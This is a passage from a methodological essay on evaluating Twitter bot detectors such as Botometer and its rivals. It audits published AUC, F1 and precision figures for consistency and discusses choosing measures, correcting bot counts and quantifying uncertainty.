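The claim does not hold for Light. Its AUC is higher than Botometer's on Botwiki-verified and Kaiser, lower on Gilani and Stock, and about the same on the other two. Averaged over the six sets, both tools have an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for D. The researchers picked Light from 1,976 candidates for its performance on these sets, so it would probably do a little worse than Botometer on new accounts. Its advantage is that it can score an account from a profile alone, which is why Antenore and colleagues used it for their Covid-19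 tweets.

The preprint also correctly notes that Light has the best specificity on every test set, but on Gilani, Midterm, Rtbust and Stock it has the lowest recall too. A stricter threshold raises any detector's specificity and lowers its recall, so Light's lead in specificity on those four sets mostly reflects its threshold. On Botwiki-verified and Kaiser, Light beats Botometer on both recall and specificity, so a stricter threshold alone can't explain its advantage over Botometer there.

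Antenore and colleagues also conclude that selecting training data works, because none of their five best models trained on all eight datasets. This is weak evidence, since only one of the 247 selections contains all eight, and five models picked at random would not include it about 98% of the time. The more interesting result is that all five of the best models trained on cresci-17, and that D needed only one other dataset, botometer-feedback.

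The Botometer results apply only to version 3, which the API stopped offering at the end of August 2020. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues tested version 4's method on several of the same collections, keeping most of the test accounts out of its training data. Average F1 over six test sets rose from 0.47 with version 3 to 0.73 with version 4. When they combined the accounts into one test, F1 rose only from 0.73 to 0.77. Cresci-stock supplies about three-quarters of the bots in the combined test, and version 3 already caught most of those, with a recall of 0.927 in the preprint.

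The two versions can therefore look far apart or nearly equal, depending on whether each dataset or each account has equal weight. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues warn that it is easy to pick test sets that make any method look bad. It would also be unfair to add the deployed version 4 to the table of six test sets, because its training data include accounts from Gilani, Rtbust, Stock, Kaiser, botwiki and Midterm.

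## Checking that published AUC and F1 figures are comparable

Researchers rarely publish the scores behind a results table, but a reader can often work out how they computed the figures in it. Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC for the same accounts must all be consistent with the same counts of bots and humans. By checking this, a reader sometimes finds that two columns with the same heading measure different things.

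### Torusdağ and colleagues' comparison

*Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022) compared four detectors using 20 public datasets. They were Botometer, the digital-DNA method of Cresci and colleagues, and two classifiers that use only profile data. Efthimion and colleagues developed one of these, a support vector machine (which fits a boundary between two classes), and Kudugunta and Ferrara developed the other, an AdaBoost classifier (which takes a weighted vote of many simple rules).

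The first experiment tested three of the detectors on datasets from the original papers, with 80% of the accounts used for training and 20% for testing. Accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96 for the Efthimion detector and 0.98 to 0.99 for the Kudugunta detector, but only 0.31 to 0.44 for the digital-DNA method. The second experiment trained the two profile detectors on those datasets and tested them on six sets of unfamiliar accounts. Accuracy fell to between 0.56 and 0.83 for Efthimion and between 0.24 and 0.88 for Kudugunta. Each detector had the higher F1 on three of the six sets.

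Torusdağ and colleagues could not run Botometer because it scored only accounts that still existed, and many had disappeared or changed. Instead, they took figures from two papers by Botometer's developers and ran the two profile detectors, Efthimion and Kudugunta, in the same set-ups. Botometer had the highest AUC in 30 of 42 combinations of training and test data, Efthimion in eight and Kudugunta in four. They concluded that evaluations need more varied datasets and that Botometer is preferable to the other detectors, though they advised treating its results with caution.

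The fall in accuracy on unfamiliar accounts is well supported, and Hays et al. and Echeverría et al. also found it using other methods. The rankings of the detectors are much less certain.

### Was AUC computed from scores or from labels?

AUC is supposed to compare scores, but software will also calculate it from yes/no labels. The result is then the mean of recall and specificity, as it was for the one-question decision trees. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because a bot outranks a human only if the detector classifies both correctly, and the two tie if they get the same label:

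AUC from labels = T(1 − F) + ½[TF + (1 − T)(1 − F)] = (T + 1 − F)/2

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proved the result and found that the Python library scikit-learn, SAS and four R packages all report it. Two Stata commands gave different AUCs for the same 169 cases, 0.604 and 0.364, because the second command gives no credit for ties.

An AUC computed from predicted labels depends on the threshold. For the ten accounts at the start, the AUC is 0.875 from scores, but from labels it would be 0.79 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.625 at 0.9 and 0.50 at 0.1. If the ROC curve is concave, the AUC from labels cannot be higher than the AUC from scores.

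The Efthimion detector's results on Cresci Stock illustrate how to check whether an AUC was computed from predicted labels. The set has 7,102 bots and 6,174 humans. A recall of 0.68 means the detector caught about 4,830 bots, and an accuracy of 0.65 means it classified about 8,630 accounts correctly. It therefore correctly classified about 3,800 humans, a specificity of 0.62. An AUC computed from labels equals the mean of recall and specificity, which here is 0.65, the same as the published AUC. One match could be a coincidence, but the detector's AUCs on the other five sets also fit to within about 0.01. These AUCs were almost certainly computed from labels, so they describe one threshold, just as F1 does.

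The original results for the Kudugunta detector seem to have the same problem. In *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection*, Kudugunta and Ferrara (2018) tried five classifiers on account data rebalanced by adding synthetic examples and removing others. Each classifier's AUC was within 0.001 of its accuracy, and for AdaBoost both were 0.9981. When the classes are equal in size, accuracy is also the mean of recall and specificity, so the near-perfect AUC is probably just the accuracy reported as AUC.

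*A Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Imbalanced Data and Future Trends* (2023) defines AUC as the mean of sensitivity (recall) and specificity, then describes it as unaffected by the threshold, which is true only of an AUC computed from scores.

On one group of datasets, the digital-DNA method had an accuracy of 0.31 and an AUC of 0.01. If the AUC were the mean of recall and specificity, neither could be above about 0.03. Accuracy always lies between those two, so it couldn't be above 0.03 either, and the two published figures can't come from the same labels. An AUC of 0.01 means that nearly every human scored higher than nearly every bot. Reversing the scores would give 0.99, which suggests that they were the wrong way round.

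The F1 figures for another group of datasets add to this suspicion. The method's F1 was 0.95 on all the accounts but 0.18 on the 20% test sample. Torusdağ and colleagues had clustered all the accounts together in both cases, so a random fifth of the accounts should give nearly the same F1. They took the poor results as evidence against the method's assumption that bots behave alike, but a mistake in the evaluation seems at least as likely.

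### Which class is positive?

The set that combines Botwiki with Botometer Feedback has 837 bots and 380 humans. On this set, the Kudugunta detector has a published precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.27. If bots are the positive class, the detector caught 0.27 × 837, or about 226 bots. With a precision of 0.14, it must have flagged 226/0.14, or about 1,610 accounts, so about 1,390 of them would have to be human, far more than the 380 humans in the set.

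The figures make sense if humans are the positive class. The same is true of Cresci Stock, where the detector's published precision is 0.79 and its recall 0.16. It then correctly called 0.16 × 6,174 = 988 humans human, and 988/0.79 = 1,251 accounts in all, of which 263 were bots. The four cells follow:

| Kudugunta on Cresci Stock | Called a bot | Called human |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual bots (7,102)** | 6,839 | 263 |
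| **Actual humans (6,174)** | 5,186 | 988 |

The detector classified 7,827 of the 13,276 accounts correctly, which matches the published accuracy of 0.59. With bots as the positive class, accuracy would have been 0.53.

Allowing for rounding, all six of the detector's published accuracies are consistent with treating humans as the positive class. None is consistent with treating bots as the positive class, though the accuracy for Celebrity with Pronbots comes close. The Efthimion figures match bots as the positive class to within about 0.01. Comparing the published F1 scores therefore means comparing how well one detector finds humans with how well the other finds bots.

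The table below compares the two detectors on the same basis. Each cell gives the Efthimion figure first and the Kudugunta figure second. The published F1 and AUC are from Torusdağ and colleagues. The middle two columns combine published values with values recomputed from the rounded figures, and the recomputed values are uncertain by about 0.01.

| Test set | Published F1 | F1 for bots | F1 for humans | AUC |
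|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botwiki, Botometer Feedback | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.29 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.25 |
| Celebrity, Pronbots | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| Cresci Stock | 0.68 / 0.27 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Cresci Rtbust | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.18 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| Gilani | 0.24 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.54 / 0.38 |
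| Vendor Purchased, Verified, Political Bots | 0.60 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| **Sets won** | 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 2 | 4 / 2 |

Kudugunta and Efthimion each have the higher published F1 on half of the six datasets. Kudugunta leads on five of them if F1 is calculated for bots, and Efthimion leads on four if it is calculated for humans. Torusdağ and colleagues also judged Efthimion better on average over the six sets. Efthimion's mean published F1 is 0.56, against 0.46 for Kudugunta, but Kudugunta leads by 0.60 to 0.56 when F1 is calculated for bots.

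AUC doesn't have this problem. Swapping the positive class makes recall and specificity change places, and their mean stays the same.

In the published figures, AUC and F1 give different detectors the best score only on Gilani. When F1 is corrected to the F1 for bots, they also do so on Cresci Stock and Cresci Rtbust.

But only two of Kudugunta's five wins are clear. On Celebrity with Pronbots and the set with purchased followers, it wins on every measure. On Cresci Stock it flagged 91% of the accounts, and its F1 of 0.72 is barely above the baseline of 0.70 from flagging every account. On Cresci Rtbust and Gilani its F1 is below that baseline and its AUC is below 0.5.

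The cause may be a small difference in code. Many programs treat the class labelled 1 as positive, and Torusdağ and colleagues used code from each detector's developers, who may not all have given that label to the same class. Readers can test this explanation by checking the labels in Torusdağ and colleagues' own code, which is on GitHub.

The positive class may even change between tables in the same paper. In a later test on Botometer Feedback, the Kudugunta detector has a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.15 after training on Cresci-17. Those figures imply that it classified about 107 accounts correctly if humans are the positive class, or about 368 if bots are. Torusdağ and colleagues counted 356 accounts that it classified correctly whichever of two datasets it had trained on. Only the second total is large enough to include them, so bots are probably the positive class in that table.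 This evidence is weaker, because the corresponding counts for the Efthimion detector add up to 527 accounts when there were only 517.

### Which F1 is it?

Besides macro F1, averages over classes include weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, and micro F1, which pools the predictions for both classes and so equals accuracy when there are only two. The table gives all of these for Cresci Stock, recomputed from the published figures.

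| F1 on Cresci Stock | Efthimion | Kudugunta |
|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Humans only | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Macro average | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Weighted average | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Micro | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Kudugunta's F1 can range from 0.27 to 0.72, and it is higher than Efthimion's only in the first row. A reader who compared Kudugunta's F1 for bots with another detector's macro F1 could easily rank the two detectors in the wrong order.

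Averaging the recall of the two classes, weighted by class size, gives πT + (1 − π)(1 − F), which is accuracy. Recall figures that match accuracy throughout a table therefore suggest weighted averaging. In Kudugunta and Ferrara's tables, recall equals accuracy, after rounding, in 30 of 32 rows. Their F1 scores are therefore probably weighted averages too, and they shouldn't be compared with another paper's F1 for bots.

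In cross-validation, a researcher can calculate F1 for each fold (each part of the data that takes a turn as the test set) and average the results, or add up the counts from all folds and calculate F1 once. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, worked through five folds with about 100 positive cases each and got an F1 of 0.744 by averaging and 0.743 by adding up the counts.

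The gap can be much larger when bots are rare. Suppose each of five folds has two bots, and a detector catches both in three folds and neither in the other two, with no false positives. The average F1 is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.60. Adding up the counts across folds gives six true positives and four false negatives, so F1 is 12/16 = 0.75.

A third method is to average precision and recall across datasets, then calculate F1 from those averages. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues seem to have done this for Botometer versions 3 and 4, for which they reported average F1 scores of 0.47 and 0.73 over six datasets. Average precision and recall were 0.52 and 0.42 for version 3, and 0.64 and 0.84 for version 4, and the harmonic means of these pairs match the reported F1 scores. The mean of the six separate F1 scores can't be higher than a score calculated this way, and is usually somewhat lower.

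AUC and F1 can also be calculated on different accounts, even when they appear in the same row of a table. In *Behavioral Modeling of Persian Instagram Users to detect Bots* (2020), the best detector has an F1 of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.99. The F1 comes from ten-fold cross-validation, but the AUC comes from a separate test sample of 30% of the accounts. Some of the gap between the two figures could therefore be due to the different accounts used.

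### Are some of the figures copied?

Copying a tool's published figures is reasonable when the tool can no longer be run, but the figures that Torusdağ and colleagues used for Botometer are apparently not Botometer's.

The 42 AUCs for Botometer version 3 come from a chart by Yang and colleagues that shows how well random forests trained on one dataset work on another. Those forests use only the 20 profile features later used for BotometerLite. Yang and colleagues reported Botometer's own AUCs in a separate table. The forests used only profiles, as their rivals did, which contradicts Torusdağ and colleagues' suggestion that Botometer won 30 of the 42 comparisons because it also uses tweets and social connections.

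The precision and recall figures for version 4 come from a chart by Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues. It shows single random forests, similar to version 3, each trained on one dataset and tested at a threshold of 0.5. The researchers included it to show why they needed a new design, and the combined forests of version 4 appear only later in their paper. Neither comparison is therefore evidence about the Botometer that people used.

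The 42 comparisons may have a further mismatch. If Torusdağ and colleagues again calculated their own AUCs from labels, and Yang and colleagues calculated theirs from scores, the comparison favours the random forests. The table doesn't include recall or accuracy, which could help check this. Eight of the 84 AUCs for the two rival detectors are exactly 0.50, the value that results from giving every account the same label, but this only hints that they were calculated from labels.

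Datasets with the same name may also differ. Torusdağ and colleagues warned that their copy of Cresci-17 had 10,894 bots and 3,474 humans, compared with 7,049 and 2,764 in the paper that supplied the Botometer figures. Their Celebrity dataset has 19,997 accounts, over three times as many as Yang and colleagues counted. The larger number is not a misprint, because the published results for Celebrity with Pronbots fit it.

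Botometer may still be the best of the four detectors. In the master's thesis *Makine öğrenmesi tabanlı twıtter sosyal bot tespit sistemlerinin performanslarının değerlendirilmesi*, Torusdağ (2020) also ranked it first, then examined it in five bot scenarios and found that it did poorly in four.

### Checking by computer

Fazekas and Kovács developed a computer test that does some of this arithmetic more thoroughly. It tries every possible number of true positives and works out which numbers of true negatives would give each published score, allowing for rounding. If no pair of whole numbers fits all the scores, either a score is wrong or the experiment was not as described.

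In one example, a test set has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, and the researchers report three scores to four decimal places, including an accuracy of 0.6801. Only two combinations of true-positive and true-negative counts match all three scores. If the reported accuracy were 0.6811, no combination would match.

*mlscorecheck* (2023) describes a free Python package that runs the test. The user enters the scores, their rounding and the details of the experiment. The package doesn't test AUC, but a reader who suspects that an AUC was computed from predicted labels can enter it as balanced accuracy. For scores averaged over folds, the package can check accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy, but not F1.

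Such mismatches also occur outside bot detection. Fazekas and Kovács had earlier used a similar test on more than 100 papers about finding blood vessels in retinal images. The papers used the same test images, yet most ranked their algorithms by figures that could not be compared directly.

### The audit

1. Multiply recall by the number of bots, then divide by precision to get the number of accounts flagged. If this implies more wrongly flagged humans than the test set contains, bots are not the positive class or one of the figures is wrong.
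2. Rebuild the four cells with each class as positive and see which version gives the published accuracy. Then calculate F1 for bots for every tool.
3. Compare AUC with the mean of recall and specificity. If they match on row after row, AUC probably came from labels.
4. Compare recall with accuracy, and F1 with the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If recall always equals accuracy, the averages are probably weighted by class. If F1 doesn't match the harmonic mean, look for an average over classes or folds.
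5. Trace every copied figure to its original table or chart, and check the tool's version, its training data, the test accounts and the threshold.
6. If the published figures can't settle a question, ask the researchers for the four counts and the scores. Until then, don't rank the tools on the columns in doubt.

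## Choosing and reporting a measure for the intended use

Even when two tools' figures are comparable, which tool is better may depend on the intended use. Pew Research Center chose its Botometer threshold of 0.43 to estimate the overall level of automation. It explained that judging individual accounts would have called for a threshold with fewer false positives. That use would have required a different measure of success, even though the Botometer scores would have been the same.

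| Purpose | Main measure | Report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a scoring method | AUC or precision-recall area | Calibration, if users will read the scores as probabilities |
| Accusing or suspending accounts | Precision at the expected prevalence | Number of people wrongly flagged |
| Removing bots from a dataset | Recall at a false positive rate fixed beforehand | Share of accounts and of posts removed |
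| Estimating how many bots there are | Count corrected for both kinds of error | Estimates with other plausible error rates |
| Collecting examples of bots to study | F1 | Precision and recall |

Developers rarely know what threshold their users will choose, so they need a measure that doesn't depend on one. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) uses AUC for this reason. If all users will start with the highest-scoring accounts, the area under the precision-recall curve is better. For a moderation team that can check 200 accounts a day, the share of bots among the top 200 is a more direct measure than either.

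### The trade that F1 implies

F1 suits someone who wants a reasonably accurate and complete list of bots and has no firm view on whether missing a bot is worse than flagging a human. It works best when the test accounts include about the same share of bots as the collection being studied.

But anyone who maximizes F1 is accepting a particular trade between errors. A tool with calibrated scores and a maximum F1 of 0.80 has its best threshold at half of that, 0.40. Flagging ten accounts with that score catches four bots and six humans on average, or 1.5 humans for each extra bot. In general:

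humans flagged per extra bot = (2 − maximum F1) / maximum F1

This comes to 3 humans per bot when the maximum F1 is 0.50, and 9 when it is 0.20. Someone who tunes every tool for F1 therefore accepts more wrongly flagged people per bot from a weak detector than from a strong one, which few people would choose to do deliberately.

F-beta, a variant of F1, lets the evaluator give recall more or less weight. With beta set to 0.5, which favours precision, the best threshold is 0.8 times the maximum score, compared with half the maximum score for F1. A tool that reaches 0.80 on this measure would flag accounts with at least a 64% chance of being bots. The trade-off between precision and recall still varies with the quality of the tool, though.

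### Accusing or removing accounts

Someone who plans to name or suspend accounts needs to know how many of the flagged accounts will belong to people. That depends on prevalence, which nobody knows exactly. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* cites three figures for Twitter: the 2017 estimate of 9% to 15% of accounts, 5% according to the company's 2021 annual report (for spam or false accounts), and up to 20% according to Elon Musk.

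It makes sense to calculate precision at both ends of the range of bot prevalence. Light, the 19-feature detector of Antenore and colleagues, had a recall of 0.784 and a false positive rate of 0.036 on Midterm. With those error rates, its precision would be 53% if 5% of accounts were bots and 84% if 20% were. Even at 84%, about one in six accounts flagged as bots would be human.

High precision requires a very low false positive rate. Suppose 5% of accounts are bots, and a platform wants 95% of its suspensions to be correct while catching half the bots. The false positive rate must then be below 0.14%. Showing that a tool meets this limit requires many accounts labelled as human. If a tool flags none of n human accounts, the upper end of the 95% interval for its false positive rate is about 3/n, so the platform would need to test about 2,200 human accounts without a false positive.

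A low flagged share does not guarantee good precision either. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* re-examines a study of vaccine-critical tweets in which Botometer scored 5,124,906 accounts and the researchers counted 197,971 of them, just under 4%, as bots. The critics listed 132 of the flagged accounts, 11 of which no longer existed, and judged nearly all those they inspected by hand to be false positives. This is possible because a false positive rate of 4% would produce that many flags even in a collection with no bots.

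### Removing bots from a dataset

Researchers who clean a dataset can usually accept losing some human accounts, as long as the loss is small and doesn't distort the sample. They can set a limit on the false positive rate and choose the tool that catches the most bots within that limit.

Suppose 10% of 100,000 accounts are bots, and a tool catches 70% of them when its false positive rate is limited to 2%. The researcher removes 7,000 bots and 1,800 people, and bots make up 3.3% of the remaining accounts. With a limit of 10%, the tool catches 85% of the bots, which lowers their remaining share to 1.8% but removes 9,000 people. The 2% limit is probably better for a study of public opinion, since the 10% limit removes 7,200 more people to catch 1,500 more bots.

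It also matters which people are mistaken for bots. In *A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods*, Antenore and colleagues used Light on tweets about President Trump's handling of the pandemic. Light flagged 18.26% of the accounts, and removing them would delete 55.73% of the tweets. If Light tends to mistake very active people for bots, the cleaned dataset would under-represent the people who tweeted most.

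Checking flagged accounts by hand can keep many human accounts from being removed by mistake. Berriche (2024), in *Tu crois que c'est vrai?*, a French doctoral thesis about people who encounter and share fake news, checked 272 accounts with bot scores above 0.4. Only 11 looked like possible bots, and Berriche excluded none of them. Deleting every account above the threshold would have removed 261 apparent humans. The check did not cover accounts below 0.4, so it doesn't show how many bots the tool missed.

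### Correcting a bot count

A researcher who only wants to count bots doesn't need to know which accounts are bots. Missed bots and wrongly flagged humans can cancel out in the count, so a tool that makes many errors of both kinds may still give the right total by luck.

The flagged share consists of the bots a tool catches and the humans it wrongly flags:

flagged share = πT + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives the corrected share of bots:

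π = (flagged share − F) / (T − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a tool catches 80% of bots, wrongly flags 5% of humans and flags 20% of a collection, the corrected share of bots is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 20%, the same as the flagged share. If it flags 7% of the collection, the corrected share is 2.7%, because most of the flagged accounts are human.

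The right T and F are hard to find. Antenore and colleagues applied Light to English tweets from five Covid-19 topics. It flagged about 7% of the accounts in two topics from January 2020, Outbreak (64,602 accounts) and Wuhan (103,916). It flagged about 10% in Covid, 12% in Lockdown and 18% in Trump. The researchers reported these shares as the proportions of bots, without correcting them.

They had also measured Light's error rates on six test sets. The table below shows the bot shares recomputed from three of the flagged shares, using each test set's error rates.

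| Error rates from | T | F | 7% flagged | 12% flagged | 18.3% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botwiki-verified | 0.857 | 0.005 | 7.6% | 13% | 21% |
| Midterm | 0.784 | 0.036 | 4.5% | 11% | 20% |
| Kaiser | 0.807 | 0.049 | 2.8% | 9% | 18% |
| Gilani | 0.172 | 0.059 | 10% | 54% | Above 100% |
| Rtbust | 0.131 | 0.072 | Below 0 | 81% | Above 100% |
| Stock | 0.285 | 0.268 | Below 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

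With 7% flagged, the estimates range from below zero to 10%. An estimate is impossible whenever the flagged share is outside the range between F and T. Light flagged 26.8% of the humans on Stock, so at that rate it should flag 26.8% of accounts even in a collection with no bots. It flagged only 7% of the Wuhan accounts, so its false positive rate there must have been much lower, and the error rates from Stock do not apply to the Covid-19 tweets.

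A possible result can still be wrong, because the formula divides by T − F, which magnifies any error in the flagged share when the two rates are close together. With the Gilani rates, a change of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by nearly nine points. If the "about 7%" were really 6.5% or 7.5%, the estimate would be 5% or 14% instead of 10%.

Error rates differ between datasets because they contain different kinds of bots and people. Light catches most self-declared bots but few of the retweeting bots in Rtbust, and nobody knows which kind was more common in the Covid-19 topics. Picking the test set that gives the most believable answer would not solve this, because the researcher would then be choosing the result.

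Comparisons between topics are more reliable. If T and F are the same in two topics and T is larger than F, the topic with the larger share of flagged accounts also has the larger share of bots. Light may therefore be right that the Trump topic had a larger share of bots than Wuhan, even if neither share is accurate. However, T and F could differ between topics if one attracts the kinds of people the tool often misjudges.

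A better correction uses labels from the collection itself. Suppose Light flags 7% of a collection, and a researcher labels random samples of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged accounts. If 120 of the flagged accounts and 4 of the unflagged accounts are bots, the estimate is:

0.07 × 0.60 + 0.93 × 0.02 = 0.042 + 0.019 = 6.1%

This calculation does not require T or F from another dataset. Its weak point is the second sample, in which four of the 200 accounts were bots. That is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the unflagged accounts could add anywhere from 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points to the total. Most of the labelling effort should therefore go to those accounts.

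### Three tools on the same discussions

The choice of tool can matter as much as the correction. In *Bot, or not?*, Martini, Samula and colleagues (2021) tested 122,884 accounts that had taken part in political discussions in five Western democracies, using Botometer, Tweetbotornot and a "heavy automation" rule based on how often an account posts. All three methods found bots in every discussion, but their results differed greatly. The researchers concluded that neither checking by hand nor combining the methods solves the basic problem.

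Combining methods often replaces one error with another. If three tools each catch 60% of the bots and their errors are independent, all three will flag only 22% of the bots. A researcher who counts as bots only the accounts that all three flag will have fewer false positives but will miss most of the bots.

Bot detectors also gave different results for the Twitter discussion of the Australian bushfires. An analysis with Tweetbotornot, reported by the news site ZDNet, had indicated widespread bot-like behaviour in tweets with the hashtag #ArsonEmergency. In *#ArsonEmergency and Australia's "Black Summer"* (2020), Botometer rated most of the 2,512 accounts checked from the discussion as human. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers who used Botometer looked for high probabilities of full automation, while Tweetbotornot may also pick up troll-like behaviour by people.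 The 2,512 accounts also weren't a random sample.

*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022) reports that, on labelled datasets, Botometer also detected most of the bots that Tweetbotornot detected, whereas an earlier study had found very little overlap in political data. But the newer comparison counts only correctly detected bots. Two tools can agree on the obvious bots in a labelled dataset and still flag quite different people by mistake, and in a real discussion those people may make up much of the flagged list.

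### Thresholds and missing accounts in recent studies

A bot count can also change substantially with the threshold. Elmas found that of 834,749 accounts people had looked up on Botometer, 31.5% scored 0.2 or less and 16.5% scored 0.8 or more at the first check. About half were in between, where a moderate change in the threshold could change the label. People chose which accounts to check, so the proportions may differ in a random sample.

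In *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) studied retweets among core participants in the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests. They found that people with more exposure to bots at the peak of the protests later lost more of the ties among their human contacts. To test whether their conclusions depended on the choice of threshold, they estimated their models at 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. This is good practice because it tests the finding itself as well as the number of accounts classed as bots.

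The paper's description of the bot share as "not sensitive" to the threshold is less convincing, because the share ranged from 42% to 55%, a difference of about 12,000 accounts in a network of 92,078. The paper counts 27,221 humans and 50,982 bots, which leaves 13,875 accounts in neither group, so bots are 55% of all accounts but 65% of labeled accounts. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, a 2024 study that classed 48% of its accounts as bots, also repeats its main analyses at several thresholds.

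Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, averaged their bot counts over 16 thresholds instead of choosing one. They counted the bots among accounts that spread false claims about cancer at every threshold from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale, in steps of 0.1. On average, 48.5% of the accounts counted as bots.

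In effect, averaging counts an account with a score of 3.2 as half a bot, because it is at or above eight of the 16 thresholds. An account with a score of 4 or more counts as a whole bot, and one below 2.5 doesn't count. Averaging avoids an abrupt cut-off but hides how much the result would change as the threshold moved from 2.5 to 4. A reader would learn more from the separate results at each threshold. If the scores were calibrated for these accounts, the researchers could have estimated the number of bots by adding up the probabilities, without using a threshold.

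Missing accounts may matter more here than the threshold. Of the 96,836 accounts, only 66.9% received a score. Twitter had suspended 14.2%, another 13.3% no longer existed, 4.5% were protected and 1.1% had no tweets left. The overall share of bots would be 32% if none of the missing accounts were bots and 66% if all of them were. Karami and colleagues were studying whether Twitter's measures, including suspensions, reduced the number of bots, so readers would most want to know about the suspended accounts.

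### Uncertainty about each account

A bot score of 0.6 could mean that the detector was trained on many similar accounts, 60% of which were bots, or that it was trained on hardly any. Giroux and colleagues built a detector meant to distinguish these cases. An ordinary neural network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that turn an account's features into a score. Their Bayesian neural network instead learns a range of plausible values for each weight. For every account, it draws 10,000 sets of weights and calculates a probability with each.

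The average of these probabilities is the bot score, and their spread measures the model's uncertainty. A second output estimates the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the data. The detector classifies an account only if its score is more than three standard deviations from 0.5, and leaves the rest unclassified until someone can gather more information.

Giroux and colleagues tested this on accounts from 14 of the Bot Repository's datasets, with nearly equal numbers of bots and humans. They used two sets of features, one from Botometer and one from BLOC, which encodes an account's actions and content as strings of symbols.

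| Features | Accuracy on all accounts | Accuracy after withholding | Humans withheld | Bots withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOC | 92.5% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Botometer | 93.9% | 97.2% | 10.3% | 12.1% |

Recalculated from these figures, the detector's error rate would have been roughly 30% on the accounts for which it withheld a verdict, compared with about 3% on the others. It therefore does identify the accounts it is more likely to misclassify. This is valuable for suspensions, where a moderator can review the doubtful cases.

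How much the Bayesian method contributes is less clear, because almost any detector becomes more accurate when it skips the accounts closest to its threshold. A random forest had a slightly higher F1 for bots than the Bayesian network on all the accounts with Botometer features (0.943 against 0.939). A fair comparison would let the forest skip the same number of accounts. The test accounts also came from the same collections as the training accounts, so the results don't show whether the network would give suitably uncertain predictions for a new kind of bot.

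When a detector withholds judgement on some accounts, its F1 is calculated only on the accounts it classified. An F1 of 0.97 on the easiest 84% of accounts is therefore not comparable with another tool's F1 on all of them.

### Uncertainty in the comparison

A comparison on one set of accounts is also uncertain because another set would have given different results. Light detected 29 of the 37 bots in Midterm, a recall of 0.784. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works fairly well in small samples, runs from 0.63 to 0.89. The three-feature detector D detected 28 of 32, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.95. These figures can't establish which tool has the higher recall. Halving the width of Light's interval would take about 150 bots.

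The interval also affects the corrected count. With Midterm's false positive rate and a flagged share of 7%, a recall of 0.63 gives 5.7% bots and a recall of 0.89 gives 4.0%. This range is narrow, but it depends on the assumption that the Covid-19 accounts resemble those in Midterm. The estimates from the other test sets show that this assumption adds much more uncertainty than the small number of bots does.

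For F1, which has no simple formula for its interval, evaluators can use the bootstrap:

1. Draw bots at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the humans.
2. Calculate both tools' F1 on this new sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

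If the interval for the difference in F1 includes zero, the test doesn't show which tool has the higher F1. Both tools must be scored on the same sample each time, so that the effect of accounts that are hard for every tool largely cancels out in the difference. If the test set contains known botnets, the evaluator should draw whole botnets instead of single accounts, because a hundred copies of one spam bot provide little more evidence than one copy.

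The bootstrap also works for AUC, but DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988, is faster. For each bot, it takes the share of humans that the bot outscores. For each human, it takes the share of bots that outscore that human. The evaluator subtracts one tool's shares from the other's, account by account, and measures how much the differences vary:

standard error² = variance among bots / number of bots + variance among humans / number of humans

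Tools A and B, whose ROC curves crossed in an earlier example, had AUCs of 0.875 and 0.8125 on 4 bots and 16 humans. With tool A, each bot outscores 14 of the 16 humans. With tool B, three bots outscore all 16 and one outscores only four. The share of humans outscored is thus 0.125 lower with tool A for three of the bots and 0.625 higher for the fourth. The standard error of the difference in AUC is about 0.21 if the two humans whom tool A ranks highest are among the 12 whom tool B ranks above its lowest-scoring bot. The AUCs differ by only 0.06, so tool A's lead could easily be due to chance. With 400 bots and 1,600 humans in the same pattern, the standard error would be 0.018 and the lead would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

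Comparing the tools on the same accounts with a paired test would still not establish their ranking by AUC on Midterm. Even if the tools' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference in AUC between two tools would be about 0.009, which is more than the largest gap between any two of the three tools.

Published margins of error do not always include the uncertainty from the choice of test accounts. Giroux and colleagues report an AUC of 0.966 ± 0.001 with BLOC features, but they calculated that margin by resampling the network's weights. With about 5,500 bots and 5,500 humans, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.002 from the choice of accounts alone.

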